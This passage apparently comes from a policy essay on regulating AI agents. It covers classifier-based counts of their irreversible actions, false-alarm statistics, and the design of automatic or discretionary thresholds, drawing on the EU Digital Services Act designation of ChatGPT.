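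Counts reflect total harm better, but they also include the classifier's mistakes. If a provider's traffic grew by 60 million reversible calls, the classifier in the example would add 600,000 false alarms, more than the 480,000 irreversible actions that took place in the first 60 million calls.

False alarms distort session figures the most. A typical coding session has about 92 calls. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of calls and its mistakes are independent, a session of that length with no irreversible actions has a 60 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 6 per cent for a six-call session. The share of flagged sessions might therefore rise only because sessions have become longer.

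Some measures of extreme use need no AI judgement, because an ordinary program can record a payment's size or a turn's length. But these measures depend on few records. The longest 0.1% of a million turns is only 1,000 turns, and one large customer could account for many of them.

For a rule about total harm, a hand-corrected count of irreversible actions is the best of these indicators. The share would help the regulator judge whether the count had risen only because the provider had grown.

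### Alarms and automatic rules

Dobi and colleagues' system alerts a member of staff when a figure changes by more than the limit for that kind of content. For the three kinds they describe, it can typically detect weekly changes of about 5 to 6.5 per cent from the usual level. Before anyone accepts a change as real, the team relabels the same items, and experts check those that influenced the figure most. Sudden rises get extra scrutiny because labelling errors tend to push the figures for rare events upwards. The labels never lead directly to action against a user or a post.

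Tamkin and colleagues recommend similar caution with Clio. They treat its results as leads to check further before basing any decision on them.

The errors described above would be acceptable in an alarm about agents, because a false alarm would take the regulator and the provider a few weeks of work. An automatic rule based on the uncorrected classifier would be much harder to justify, because it would require thousands of businesses to have a person approve every payment when only 1.1 per cent of calls were irreversible.

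The invented trigger's two responses should depend on different evidence. A risk assessment takes little enough effort to start automatically the first time the reported share exceeds 2 per cent. The approval requirement should wait until reviewers have checked a sample by hand and the corrected share exceeds 2 per cent by more than its margin of error. With 10,000 well-chosen calls, that margin would be about 0.1 percentage points.

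The best argument for automatic rules is that discretionary decisions take time. In October 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than two and a half times the Digital Services Act's threshold. The European Commission hoped to finish its decision in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but did not designate the service until 31 August. The delay is more likely to have arisen because ChatGPT did not fit neatly into the Act's categories than because of measurement error, since the figure was so far above the threshold. Hajdari (2026) notes in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot classified as a search engine under the Act.

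An inquiry into agents could drag on in the same way, especially because the provider would benefit from delay. A law could prevent this by setting a deadline, perhaps 60 days, after which the approval requirement would apply unless the provider had shown that the rise came from a measurement error. The provider would then have a reason to let reviewers check a sample quickly.

Ending a duty also requires a rule. The European Commission lifts a designation only after a service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year. A similar condition for agents would stop duties from switching on and off because of errors in the quarterly figures, and would reduce the benefit of dipping briefly below 2 per cent.

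Fully automatic rules are better suited to figures that require little judgement, such as the number of agent payments a bank has cleared. Even then, the regulator would have to define an agent payment precisely. After losing its case, Zalando complained that the EU had no common method for counting users (Euronews, 2025).

A threshold that is crossed only when figures rise would miss a danger that a new classifier had hidden, or one in a cluster too small to publish. A provider should therefore also have to notify the regulator before it replaces its classifier or changes a major product default, even if its figures stay flat.
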